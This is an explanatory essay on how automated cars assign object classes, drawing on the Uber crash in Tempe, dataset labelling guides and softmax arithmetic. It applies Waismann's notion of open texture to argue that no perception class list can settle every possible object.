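# Novel object types and the open texture of perceptual categories in automated driving

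## How an automated car classifies objects and what a perception specification says

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task whenever it is active. Its perception system turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a description of the objects around the car. Most designs give each object a type, called its object class, such as vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist. Engineers settle the list of classes when they design the perception system and label its data. The list is therefore finite, but new kinds of objects keep appearing on the roads.

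Some objects that a car encounters clearly belong to a listed class but look unlike anything in the training data. Others have no suitable class. Still others are examples of what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture, meaning that the established use of a word leaves undecided whether it applies in certain possible cases. Regulators now face the practical question of whether anyone can specify in advance what a perception system must recognise. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026.

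The importance of classifying an object correctly depends on who is driving. Driver assistance systems steer or brake for a person who stays in charge, and the UN rules for them, published in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, state that a system may fail to recognise some conditions. In driverless operation, nobody in the car is responsible for noticing what the system missed.

### Following one object

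On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system under development was controlling the car, with a human operator in the driver's seat as a safeguard. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the system's records of the last seconds before the crash in its accident report, and they show how each stage of processing handled a single object.

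The car carried a lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that lidar provides precise geometry, cameras can read signs and traffic-light colours, and radar measures speed and works through rain and fog.

From these data the Uber system first detected that something occupied a spot. It then gave the object a class label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or, for unknown objects, "other". It also kept a track, the record of where the object had been at successive moments. The prediction stage combined the track with a goal, which depended on the label. An object labeled "vehicle" in a traffic lane normally received the goal of continuing along that lane. An "other" received no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. If an object's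 predicted path crossed the car's own, the planning software slowed the car or steered around the object.

Whenever the label changed, the software also ignored the object's earlier track and started over. The NTSB's timeline shows the effect of these restarts.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
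| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

The sensors first detected the woman when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. It needed roughly 40 metres to stop within the braking limits its designers had set, so it had enough room. By the time the system identified an emergency, about 23 metres were left. It then delayed braking for another second, as Uber had designed it to do because of concerns about false alarms.

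Classification was one of several causes. The operator, whose job was to intervene, was looking down, and the NTSB also faulted Uber's oversight of its operators. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes.

Newer systems blur these stages. Waymo has replaced separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights with a few large models. Tesla went further and replaced its older code with a single "end-to-end" network, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. But Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that still outputs explicit objects and their attributes alongside its internal numerical codes, partly to give engineers and on-board safety checks something definite to test. The dependence on labels is clearer in WATonomous's open-source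 software, which gets an object's type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist) from perception before looking up which lanes the object could reach, according to its *Prediction Module* documentation.

### What the class adds to a detection

An automated car needs to classify objects because how an object is likely to move depends on what kind of thing it is. A parked van and a person at the kerb may both be standing still, but the person is more likely to move into the road. Avoiding anything solid, whatever its class, would be enough for a mattress lying in the lane. It would have done little in Tempe until very late, because the woman was not in the car's lane for most of those 5.6 seconds. To brake early, the system had to predict that she would walk into the lane.

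The class assigned to an object also determines the car's legal duties. Draft UN guidance from April 2026, summarised by the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026), calls for automated driving systems to have strategies for detecting and responding to instructions from road safety agents. The car has to obey someone directing traffic but not someone waiting for a bus, even though the two can have much the same outline and position.

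Objects also differ in how much caution they require, depending on the harm a mistake would cause. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, observe that labelling a person as road surface is more dangerous than labelling a bus as a truck, although a common training method treats the two errors as equal. An object's class can matter even when nothing blocks the way. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire, where the sensible response is to turn round or take another route even though the lane beside it may be clear.

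### Training and its two kinds of error

To train an automated car's classifier, people mark the objects in recorded images or lidar scans and assign each one a class, such as "pedestrian". A training procedure then adjusts the parameters of a neural network to make its outputs match those labels as closely as it can. In the car, the class "pedestrian" is therefore whatever pattern the network has extracted from the examples, rather than a definition that someone programmed.

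*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents the process for an unusually small and open case. SMIRK is a driver-assistance system that performs emergency braking for pedestrians. Its developers built and tested it only in simulation. They generated 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures, varying each figure's speed, angle of movement and distance from the car. Another 100 scenarios contained spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, for which the car should not brake. The simulator's catalogue had no girls or female road workers. The training data used three of the eight figures.

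A network trained in this way can miss a pedestrian who is present (a false negative) or report one who is not there (a false positive). The SMIRK developers called the resulting hazards "missed pedestrian" and "ghost braking", and considered that either could kill. They rated the driver's chance of correcting a miss as high, since the driver can brake too, and the chance of counteracting a sudden unwanted stop as very low. The first rating does not apply to a driverless car, where there is no driver to correct a miss.

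Requiring stronger evidence before the system reports a pedestrian reduces false detections but increases the number of pedestrians it misses. SMIRK guards against ghost braking with a component that rejects camera images unlike the training data. This component may also reject images of a real pedestrian whose appearance is unfamiliar.

SMIRK's requirements allow the system to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres and to average no more than one false pedestrian per thousand images. The 7% limit applies to single images, and the camera supplies ten a second. Another requirement covers runs of five images, or half a second of driving. In 99% of these runs, the system must not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image. If misses occurred independently at a rate of 7%, only about 96% of runs would pass, so this requirement is stricter than the 7% limit. Independence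 is not a safe assumption, however, because a person whom the network fails to recognise in one image will probably look much the same a tenth of a second later.

### What a specification states

A perception specification defines what the perception system must report, about which objects and under which conditions. Regulators leave much of its content to the manufacturer. The draft UN rules require a system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to" the driving task but set no numerical performance thresholds, according to the law firm Sidley Austin's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer therefore has to define "relevant" in terms that a test can check.

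*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car whose object detection component must, at 50 metres from a crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The component's neural network draws boxes on an image, so "correct position" is defined as a box no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. The component must also detect people in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93 and maintain its performance across the expected range of lighting.

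Simplified, a requirement of this family reads:

> The perception system must report every pedestrian within 50 metres of the car's path, within a set time and with a set probability.

This sample pedestrian requirement has three parts. "Every pedestrian" identifies the objects the requirement covers. "Within 50 metres of the car's path" states a condition, and a full specification would add others, such as lighting and how much of the person a parked van may hide. The rest describes the required output, a report that arrives before a deadline with a stated reliability.

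These conditions are part of the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the places, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which an automated driving system is designed to work. Uber's test cars could engage their automated system only on routes the company had already mapped, and Uber limited testing to 45 mph and ruled out heavy rain and snow. SMIRK's ODD was far narrower, a rural road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who had to be upright.

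Verification means checking the system against the specification. Testers run the system on data not used for training, compare its reports with human annotators' labels, and count the errors. This makes the labels the standard of truth. If the annotators, following their labelling guide, did not mark a figure as a pedestrian, the system's failure to report that figure does not count as a false negative. A system can therefore pass verification and still miss people whom the requirement was meant to protect. Abrecht and colleagues treat differences between what engineers intend, what they specify and what the trained network does as a general hazard of the field.

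Numbers can make the distance, time and probability in the requirement more precise, but which objects it covers depends on the word "pedestrian". *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) therefore calls for both a concept specification, which sets out what the system is to perceive, and a performance specification, which gives ranges, timing and permitted uncertainty. It defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. On that definition, the woman in Tempe was a pedestrian even though she had a bicycle with her. The Uber system tracked her continuously for more than five seconds, but under three other labels, so it would have failed the sample requirement throughout.

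Even careful authors use the word "pedestrian" loosely. The requirement in Hawkins and colleagues starts with "pedestrians", but its figure of 0.93 applies to "any person" in the area, which would include cyclists. Czarnecki and Salay warn that when a concept can be interpreted in several ways, the disagreement affects which training scenes are chosen and then how they are labelled.

The drafters of the UN rules had the same problem with a broader term, "other road user". In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in its definition. Some other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the matter to a July meeting, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

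## Waismann's open texture and the argument that no class list is complete

The UN drafters can settle the question about insects by adding a sentence to their definition. But Friedrich Waismann's argument in *Verifiability* (Waismann, 1945, reprinted 1968) implies that no number of added sentences would make the definition complete. The symposium paper argues against a doctrine of the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers who wanted philosophy to meet the standards of science. Waismann had belonged to the Circle before he moved to Oxford.

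Verificationism held that the meaning of a statement is the method of checking whether it is true. Anyone who understands "There is a cat next door" should then be able to say which observations would prove it. Waismann argued that no set of observations would be enough.

### The giant cat and the radiating gold

Waismann imagined someone who goes next door, sees a cat, strokes it and makes it purr. The animal later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Waismann asked whether it would then be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Watching the animal for longer may not answer the question, because nobody who taught or learned the word "cat" expected to meet such a creature, so nobody settled what to call it.

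His other main example came from chemistry. Scientists could define gold by its spectrum, the characteristic lines in the light it emits. Waismann imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold, but also gave off a new kind of radiation. He replied to the objection that such things do not happen by saying that they might, which was enough for his purpose. People define gold to distinguish it from other metals and stop once the definition meets their needs. He concluded that "most of our empirical concepts are not delimited in all possible directions" (quoted in Shapiro and Roberts, 2019, *Open Texture and Analyticity*). He called this *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. According to Thornton's *Closing In on Open Texture* (2023), William Kneale, another speaker at the symposium, suggested "open texture" as the English version.

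The examples rest on the claim that no description of a real thing is complete. Waismann could describe his right hand by its size, shape, colour and the chemistry of its bones, but he could always add another detail. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, sets out the rest of the argument. Because people cannot completely describe things, they cannot completely define the terms for them, and so they cannot conclusively verify statements that use those terms. A triangle, by contrast, is completely described once its sides and angles are given. Waismann therefore exempted mathematical concepts from open texture, and he claimed it for most empirical concepts but not all.

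Waismann also distinguished open texture from vagueness. The usual example of a vague word is "heap", and Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the associated puzzle. Ten thousand grains make a heap, and removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, so repeated removal "proves" that a single grain is a heap. A rule, such as requiring at least a thousand grains, removes the difficulty. Shapiro and Roberts do the same for "tall" by stipulating that a tall man measures at least 1.835 metres.

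Waismann thought that no rule could remove all possible doubt about what counts as "gold": "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." Shapiro and Roberts explain the difference by what the rule-maker knows. The doubtful cases of "heap" are already known, so someone can draw a line through them, but nobody knows in advance what will raise doubt about "gold".

### A precise definition

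Shapiro and Roberts state the idea without cats. A word P has open texture if there could be an object *a* such that neither the established use of P nor the non-linguistic facts determine that P applies to *a*, and nothing determines that P does not apply to it either. With D standing for "usage and the facts determine that", this becomes:

> P has open texture if there could be an object *a* for which neither D(*a* is P) nor D(*a* is not P) holds.

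The definition requires only that there "could be" such an object, so none has to exist. But because the definition mentions facts, *a* does not count if some undiscovered fact about it would answer the question.

Shapiro and Roberts use an example from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy to show how a word with a clear application can become undecided. Ordinary use of "mother" once relied on the fact that the woman who produced the egg also carried the foetus. When medicine separated the two roles, asking which woman was the real mother became fruitless, because existing usage did not settle the question. Shapiro and Roberts note that speakers can decide the new case one way or the other, let the word take on two senses, or coin terms such as "gestational mother". Some open texture can remain after any of these changes.

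Vecht (2020), in *Open texture clarified*, gives three definitions of open texture and shows that they are equivalent. On the first, a concept has open texture when it is not fully defined with regard to unexpected questions. On the second, a concept has open texture when the set of analytic sentences that use it can change. Analytic sentences, such as "a vixen is a female fox", are true by virtue of meaning. If the UN drafters add animals to "other road user", for example, "every road user is a human being" cannot be true by definition.

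In Vecht's third version, a concept has open texture when its definition is not algebraic. In the philosophy of mathematics, an algebraic definition is typically a set of axioms, and anything that satisfies the axioms falls under the concept, as with the definition of a group. Vecht concludes that every concept has open texture except mathematical concepts with algebraic definitions. This goes further than Waismann's "most" and would cover every word on a car's class list.

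### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart brought open texture into law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example was a rule against vehicles in a park. A family car falls in the rule's core, where the rule clearly applies. Objects such as roller skates and toy cars fall in what Hart called the penumbra, where there are reasons both for and against applying it. Legislators accept this uncertainty because they have to write in general terms, since a rule that named only particular models of car would be of little use.

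Legal scholars disagree about whether Hart and Waismann meant the same thing by "open texture". Thornton argues that they did not, and that Hart's version is closer to ordinary vagueness. Ogleznev likewise notes that Hart's doubtful cases are fringe examples that people already know about. The difference matters for class lists because drafters can write rulings into the labelling guide only for cases they can think of, such as roller skates. Nobody drafting a park rule in 1961 could have ruled on hoverboards, which Ogleznev adds to the list of doubtful vehicles.

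On Hart's account, whoever applies a rule to a new case asks whether it resembles the plain case sufficiently in relevant respects. A judge can take weeks over that question after the event, but an automated car has to decide whether to slow down while the object is still in front of it.

### The argument applied to perception

Waismann's reasoning applies to the sample pedestrian requirement, under which the system must report every pedestrian within 50 metres of the car's path.

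1. The requirement covers an object only if the object is a pedestrian.
2. "Pedestrian" has open texture, so there could be an object that usage and the facts leave undecided.
3. Suppose that such an object is within 50 metres, and that the system does not report it as a pedestrian but makes no other mistake. Nothing then settles whether the system has met the requirement.
4. Engineers can add a rule that decides this object. They have to write the rule in further empirical words, which also have open texture.
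5. The amended requirement therefore has possible undecided objects of its own, and so does every later version.

Reporting the object does not avoid the problem in step 3. The system would then have met this requirement whatever the object is, but a specification also limits false reports, as SMIRK's does, and whether this report was false would be undetermined. One of the two requirements therefore has no definite result, whether or not the system reports the object.

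Testers count errors against an annotator's label, but in a borderline case another annotator could have chosen a different label without making a mistake. *Why Open Texture?* (Imocrante and Zanetti, 2020) describes Stewart Shapiro's account of such cases, in which competent speakers may decide either way as long as they stay consistent with what they have already said.

A rule that uses exact measurements can still depend on an open-textured word, even though using measurements instead of words looks like the easiest way to escape step 4. Mathematicians have closed some of their concepts in a similar way. *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* gives the example of "computability", which was once open-textured and is now arguably closed. The 10% tolerance that Hawkins and colleagues allow for the box around a pedestrian is exact, but the rule still uses the word "pedestrian"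 and does not specify whether an umbrella or a rucksack is part of one.

Imocrante and Zanetti find a circularity in the idea that open texture goes "all the way down". If "pedestrian" has open texture because its definition contains other words with open texture, the same question arises about those words. This is a fair criticism of the idea as an explanation. But the numbered argument requires only that the words available for writing rules have open texture, whatever the reason. Vecht's result and cases such as "mother" support that claim independently of the explanation.

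There is also a logical gap between steps 4 and 5. A rule can contain open-textured words without being open-textured. For example, "is a cat or is not a cat" applies to everything, including giant cats. Step 5 holds only for rules that sort objects in some useful way.

Even with that restriction, the conclusion is about possible objects. Nobody can certify that a specification settles how to classify everything that might appear on a road, but this gives no reason to expect that a particular car will ever meet an object whose classification is unsettled.

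### Unseen instances, missing classes and undecided cases

For most objects that a perception system fails on, it is already clear whether a given category applies. The car may respond wrongly to an object for different reasons, and each needs a different fix.

An unseen instance clearly belongs to a listed class but looks or moves unlike the training examples. SMIRK's simulator had no girls in its catalogue of human figures. A girl crossing the road is clearly a pedestrian, so if SMIRK missed her, its developers would know it had made an error and could add girls to the training data.

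A class list that contains only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists has no suitable entry for a kangaroo. Engineers can repair this gap by adding the missing class and collecting examples. A system that fails to detect a kangaroo has a serious fault, but the fault is not open texture in Waismann's sense, because neither ordinary usage nor biology leaves any doubt that a kangaroo is an animal. The same is true of the failure in Australia, where kangaroos confused Volvo's animal detection.

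In an undecided case, neither usage nor the specification settles which class applies. One example is a person crossing the road on motorised roller skates. Czarnecki and Salay's definition of a pedestrian excludes riders. The skater wears the skates like shoes but is propelled by a motor, like a moped rider. An engineer could know everything about the skates and still not know whether this person counts as a rider. Collecting more images would not help until someone decided how to label them. A drafter who has thought of the skater can make that decision now, but Waismann claims that another case the drafter has not thought of will always be possible.

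An object can move from one of these categories to another. If a regulator ruled that motorised skaters are a separate class, their classification would no longer be undecided, but cars with older lists would be missing that class. Even after engineers added it, a skater on an unusual model might still be an unseen instance of the class.

The woman killed in Tempe was plainly a pedestrian, so open texture does not explain that crash.

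### Whether science fixes the classes

Many philosophers now reject Waismann's example of gold. Following Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, they hold that "gold" names a natural kind, a category whose boundary exists in nature for science to discover. On this view gold was always the element with atomic number 79, even when people identified it by its spectrum. Waismann's radiating substance is gold if and only if its atoms have 79 protons. Whether it was gold had a correct answer in 1945, even if people then did not know what to call it.

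Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the metaphysics behind this view. They reply that people classify things for many purposes, not only scientific ones. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce, while botanists have more reason to group them with oranges. Scientists also do not aim for definitions that settle every conceivable case. Biologists, for instance, are concerned with creatures on this planet, or at most with others with a similar evolutionary history.

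A more direct reply is that few words in a class list name natural kinds. "Vehicle" names artefacts, as does "car", which Shapiro and Roberts list among the words for which open texture seems intuitively right. "Pedestrian" describes what a person is doing, and someone stops being a pedestrian by getting on a bicycle, without any biological change. The objection has some force for "animal" and "human being", whose boundaries science may well fix closely enough for any road. Even then, much remains to be decided. Zoologists agree that insects are animals, but the experts in the UN discussion still had to ask whether a car should respond to them.

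### Undecided or merely unknown

Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticises Waismann for not separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The cat passage shows how the two can be confused. Waismann begins by asking whether an observer can be certain that there is a cat next door, and ends by asking what to call a creature whose strange behaviour is in full view. Ben-Yami traces open texture to Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose drafts Waismann had access to, and recommends Wittgenstein's version as more precise.

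A dim shape 80 metres away in fog may be a person or a litter bin, and a better sensor or a few more seconds would show which it is. No sensor can settle how to classify the motorised skater in full daylight, because nobody has decided which class the skater belongs to. Engineers who confused the two problems might spend money on lidar when they need a better definition. The network's confidence scores may not reveal the mistake, since they can be low for both the shape and the skater.

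Ben-Yami's criticism applies to how Waismann presented his idea. The numbered argument relies instead on Shapiro and Roberts's definition, which counts an object as undecided only if the facts about it do not settle the matter. Shapiro and Roberts advise against putting too much weight on Waismann's language of verification.

Another of Ben-Yami's complaints is that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries. The complaint bears on neural networks, which learn their boundaries from labelled examples. A trained classifier produces some output for every image, so its boundary leaves nothing undecided. But if engineers tried to remove the open texture of "pedestrian" by letting the word mean whatever the network reports as a pedestrian, the network could never be wrong, and testing it would be pointless. Verification needs a standard outside the network, and that standard consists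 of human words and labels.

### Possibilities too remote to matter

A safety engineer could reasonably reply that giant cats are not a road hazard, and a distinction from Shapiro and Roberts supports this. They call a term precise if its application is settled in every possible situation, and clear if it is settled well enough in the situations where people actually use it. Communication needs only clarity, and bizarre thought experiments do not count against a term's clarity. By the same reasoning, a perception specification must be clear within the operational design domain but need not be precise beyond it.

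SMIRK comes close to this ideal because its developers tested it only in simulation. The simulation contained only objects they had put there, so no undecided object could appear. The argument from open texture is therefore not a criticism of a specification for that simulated world.

However, developers do not choose what appears on a public road, and manufacturers keep inventing things for people to ride. Unlike "cat", words for artefacts and social roles are exposed to this kind of change. For example, "mother" was clear enough for ordinary purposes until technology separated roles that had always gone together. Whether such changes happen often enough to affect safety is a statistical question that analysing the word "pedestrian" cannot answer.

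Automated cars are also less able than people to cope when a word's meaning becomes unclear. Shapiro and Roberts observe that language can evolve when new situations arise. A person who sees an unfamiliar device on the pavement can hesitate, describe it, and learn a name for it later. An automated car has to act with the class list it had when it set out, before its engineers can amend the specification.

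### A class called "anything else"

There is a simple way to make a class list exhaustive, and Uber's software already used it with its label "other". If C₁ to Cₙ are the named classes, a list with a catch-all class has this form:

> C₁, or C₂, or … or Cₙ, or none of these.

A class list that ends with a catch-all for anything outside the named classes covers every object, including objects that nobody has imagined, just as everything either is a cat or is not a cat. Such a list refutes the claim that no finite list can cover everything. The catch-all is also useful in practice, because a system without a suitable class for a kangaroo can at least report that something is there.

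However, the boundary of the catch-all can also be unclear. An object belongs to "anything else" only if it belongs to none of the named classes, so every doubt about whether something is a pedestrian can become a doubt about whether it belongs in the catch-all. Suppose the motorised skater is either a pedestrian or something outside all the named classes. The skater then certainly belongs somewhere on the list, but nothing determines in which class. If the system reports "other", it may or may not have missed a pedestrian, as in step 3.

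Engineers could add a rule that all doubtful objects go into the catch-all. An object would then count as a pedestrian only if it was clearly one, and people can disagree about what is clear. A numerical threshold on the network's confidence score would avoid that disagreement and give every detected object a definite label, but testers would still need to know whether the label was correct. The catch-all rule could also put some people into the class for which the car has the least information. The opposite rule, treating every doubtful object as a pedestrian, would give people more protection but cause more unnecessary braking.

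What counts as an object is also unclear. The catch-all covers every object, but someone still has to decide whether a cloud of steam is an object, and whether a woman pushing a bicycle is one object or two.

The car also has to respond to objects in the catch-all class, "anything else". These objects share only the fact that they fit no other class, so membership is little help in predicting how they will move. A mattress will stay where it is, a plastic bag may blow across the road, and a deer may suddenly run. Uber's rule that every "other" is stationary is right for the mattress but was wrong for the woman in Tempe. If the system instead assumed that everything in the class might run into its path, the car would brake for plastic bags, with the dangers of ghost braking. To do better, engineers have to divide the catch-all further, perhaps by size or by whether the object seems alive,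 and those divisions will have doubtful cases too.

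## How class lists are made and what happens to an object outside them

Annotators settle cases like the motorised skater by following a labelling guide, written instructions on what to mark and which class to give it. The guide is the working definition of each class. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025) reprints the guide for the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of Waymo's driving data. Under that guide, people "riding kick scooters (including electric kick scooters), segways, skateboards, etc." are pedestrians, and the "etc." presumably covers powered skates. *InfraParis* (2023), another dataset of street scenes, groups people on rollerblades with the riders of bicycles and motorbikes. Both choices are defensible, and a network trained on either dataset will learn that dataset's choice as if it were a fact about skaters.

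### Who writes the definitions

Contractors often choose a dataset's classes and define them for labellers. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, says it chose the classes for nuScenes, a driving dataset it developed with the car-technology firm Aptiv, and wrote the labellers' instructions. The nuScenes database stores a name and a short description for each class, but Scale AI's *A Gentle Introduction to nuScenes* refers readers to those instructions for the definitions.

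Cost, rarity and sensor limits all influence the class list. *MicroVision* (2026), a dataset filmed from a bicycle and an e-scooter, has five classes: pedestrian, cyclist, e-scooterist, parked bicycle and parked e-scooter. It counts tricycles as bicycles because Swedish vehicle standards do, and leaves out mopeds and large delivery cycles because too few appeared. *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a lidar dataset, dropped a separate class for riders because a single scan has too few points to distinguish the person from the vehicle. It also counts anyone standing within arm's reach of a motorcycle as a motorcyclist.

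*Argoverse 2* (2023) instead added rare classes, because developers could not use existing datasets to test how well their systems detected pushchairs and wheelchairs. Of its 30 classes, 26 have at least 6,000 labelled boxes.

Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, observe that such datasets in effect specify what perception systems must do, and that developers also use them for verification. But the datasets' class definitions conflict. Working from German traffic law instead, Mori and colleagues arrived at 49 legal and safety categories, compared with 23 classes in nuScenes. Commercial cars may use lists that differ from all of these, since the published ones exist mainly for research.

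### Six hard cases

Even within one dataset, the number of classes depends on the labelling task. Waymo's *Perception* dataset has four classes for boxes drawn in lidar data (vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs) and only the first three for boxes drawn in camera images. It has 23 classes for individual lidar points, none of them for animals, and 28 for video pixels, including "Ground Animal" and "Bird". A dog crossing the road can therefore be labelled as an animal in the video pixels, but not in the lidar points or the boxes.

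The table compares the box labels of three datasets. Waymo's entries follow its written guide where the guide has a rule. The entries for nuScenes and Argoverse 2 show the class whose name fits best. The full list of Argoverse 2 classes appears in *Argoverse 2*, part of the py123d software documentation.

| Case | Waymo (4 or 3 classes) | nuScenes (23) | Argoverse 2 (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | No class of its own | Wheelchair, a subclass of pedestrian | Wheelchair |
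| Scooter rider | Pedestrian | Personal mobility, a subclass of pedestrian | Wheeled rider |
| Person pushing a bicycle | Pedestrian, with the bicycle outside the box | No combined class | No combined class |
| Animal | No class | Animal | Animal, or dog |
| Mannequin | "not labeled" | No class of its own | No class of its own |
| Person on a poster | "not labeled" | No class of its own | No class of its own |

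Longer lists settle some of these cases by name, but not the last two. A mannequin in a shop doorway is shaped like a pedestrian, so an annotator needs a rule, and Waymo's guide provides one: "Mannequins, statues, billboards, posters, or reflections of people are not labeled." A sample specification in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) uses the word "live" to the same effect, defining a pedestrian as "Any live person on foot".

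That definition excludes wheelchair users, who are not on foot. The DARS sample classes them as riders and adds a label that flags them for the software that predicts speeds. *InfraParis* also classes them as riders, while nuScenes classes them as a kind of pedestrian. *PMMA* (2026), a dataset of people with mobility aids, treats a wheelchair and the people with it as a single unit and has a separate category for someone pushing an empty one. A developer who merges datasets that class wheelchair users differently will train one network on contradictory labels.

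The guides are more consistent about a person pushing a bicycle, the case that matters for Tempe. *InfraParis* and the DARS sample class such a person as a pedestrian. Waymo's guide does too, and excludes the bicycle from the box. *MicroVision* labels the pedestrian and the vehicle separately. SemanticKITTI is the exception, since its arm's-reach rule would class someone wheeling a motorcycle along the road as a motorcyclist.

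A class can also be on the list but have very few examples in the data. According to *data card nuScenes*, the dataset has 208,240 boxes for adult pedestrians, 787 for animals, 503 for wheelchairs and 395 for personal mobility. One wheelchair filmed for several seconds produces many boxes, so the dataset contains fewer than 503 different wheelchairs.

### The arithmetic of a fixed list

A trained classifier gives every class on its list a score, which can be any positive or negative number. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares:

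> pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the score for class i, pᵢ is its share, n is the number of classes and e is about 2.718. Suppose a list has three classes and the network produces these scores for some object:

| Class | Score z | e^z | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.57 |
| Cyclist | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.35 |
| Vehicle | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.09 |

The middle column adds up to 12.98, and each share is that row's figure divided by this total. The shares therefore sum to one, apart from rounding, whatever the object is. For a wheelie bin rolling down a hill, the classifier still divides all its confidence among pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle, and the largest share is at least a third.

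The shares also don't show how weak the evidence was. Subtracting 10 from every score gives −8.0, −8.5 and −9.9, and scores that low might mean that the object hardly resembles anything on the list. The shares stay the same, because the subtraction multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same amount. A share of 0.57 for "pedestrian" means that this class fits better than the other two. Reading it as a 57% chance that the object is a pedestrian assumes that the list contains the right answer.

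The labelling guide affects the network through training, which uses these same numbers. The usual procedure penalises the network by −ln p, where p is the share it gave to the annotator's class. To reduce the penalty, the procedure raises the score of that class in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the score of every other class in proportion to that class's share. If the object in the table is a scooter rider and the guide classes scooter riders as pedestrians, the penalty is 0.56, and the adjustments are +0.43 for pedestrian, −0.35 for cyclist and −0.09 for vehicle. For the same image, a guide that classed scooter riders as cyclists would raise the penalty to 1.06 and change the first two adjustments to −0.57 and +0.65.

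### Objects that become background

A detector may force an unlisted object into a listed class, but it may also treat the object as background. Detectors have to locate objects as well as classify them, and many do so by examining thousands of candidate regions in an image. Most of these regions contain road, sky or wall, so designers add a score for "background" to the scores for the listed classes. During training, a region that closely matches an annotator's box takes the class of that box, and most of the remaining regions count as examples of background. This procedure cannot distinguish an empty stretch of road from an object that nobody labelled.

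Adding a background score of 3.0 to the example changes the shares to 0.61 for background, 0.22 for pedestrian, 0.14 for cyclist and 0.03 for vehicle. The detector would then normally discard the region and report nothing. Other detectors use a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class instead of softmax, but they also report nothing when an object scores low on all of them.

Developers want much of this behaviour. *MicroVision* includes images containing none of its five classes, about 5% of the dataset, to reduce false detections in empty scenes. The behaviour becomes a problem when an unlabelled object is something a car should avoid. If one of the delivery cycles left out of the dataset's labels appears in a training image, the network learns to treat it as background, like the tarmac beneath it. Leaving mannequins unlabelled has a subtler effect, because it gives the network person-shaped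 examples of background.

Ambiguous objects can also go unlabelled. Under Waymo's guide, annotators leave out an object if they cannot tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. A detector is then not penalised in a test for ignoring the object, but reporting it may count as a false positive. The rule keeps guesses out of the labels, but neither training nor testing then rewards caution about figures that are hard to make out.

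Some datasets limit the damage by marking what their annotators did not label. Waymo marks some areas, such as the far side of a motorway, as "No Label Zones", and its scoring software accounts for detections that overlap them. *InfraParis* annotators marked uncertain objects as "unlabeled" and recorded any new type of object they found. Developers can leave marked regions out of training, so that the network learns nothing about them instead of learning that they are empty. Both methods depend on an annotator noticing the object.

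A detection task can still leave out objects that the dataset labels. The standard nuScenes detection task merges several of the dataset's 23 classes and assigns others, including animal, wheelchair, pushchair and personal mobility, to "void", which it does not test. If a developer trains a detector only on the remaining classes and does not mask the void objects, the detector is trained to treat the contents of the dataset's 503 wheelchair boxes as background.

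A car can still detect an object that the camera's output doesn't label, since lidar can register that something solid is there. Some detectors also have a separate output for unknown objects, such as Uber's "other".

### What the labels did in Tempe

Uber's system kept detecting the woman pushing her bicycle across the road in Tempe, but it discarded her tracking history each time it changed her label. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, in one case after only a tenth of a second, the system did predict movement. It still predicted the wrong path, because it assigned vehicles and bicycles the goal of continuing along their lane, and she was walking across it. A steady label of "bicycle" would have preserved her history but left her with the same wrong goal.

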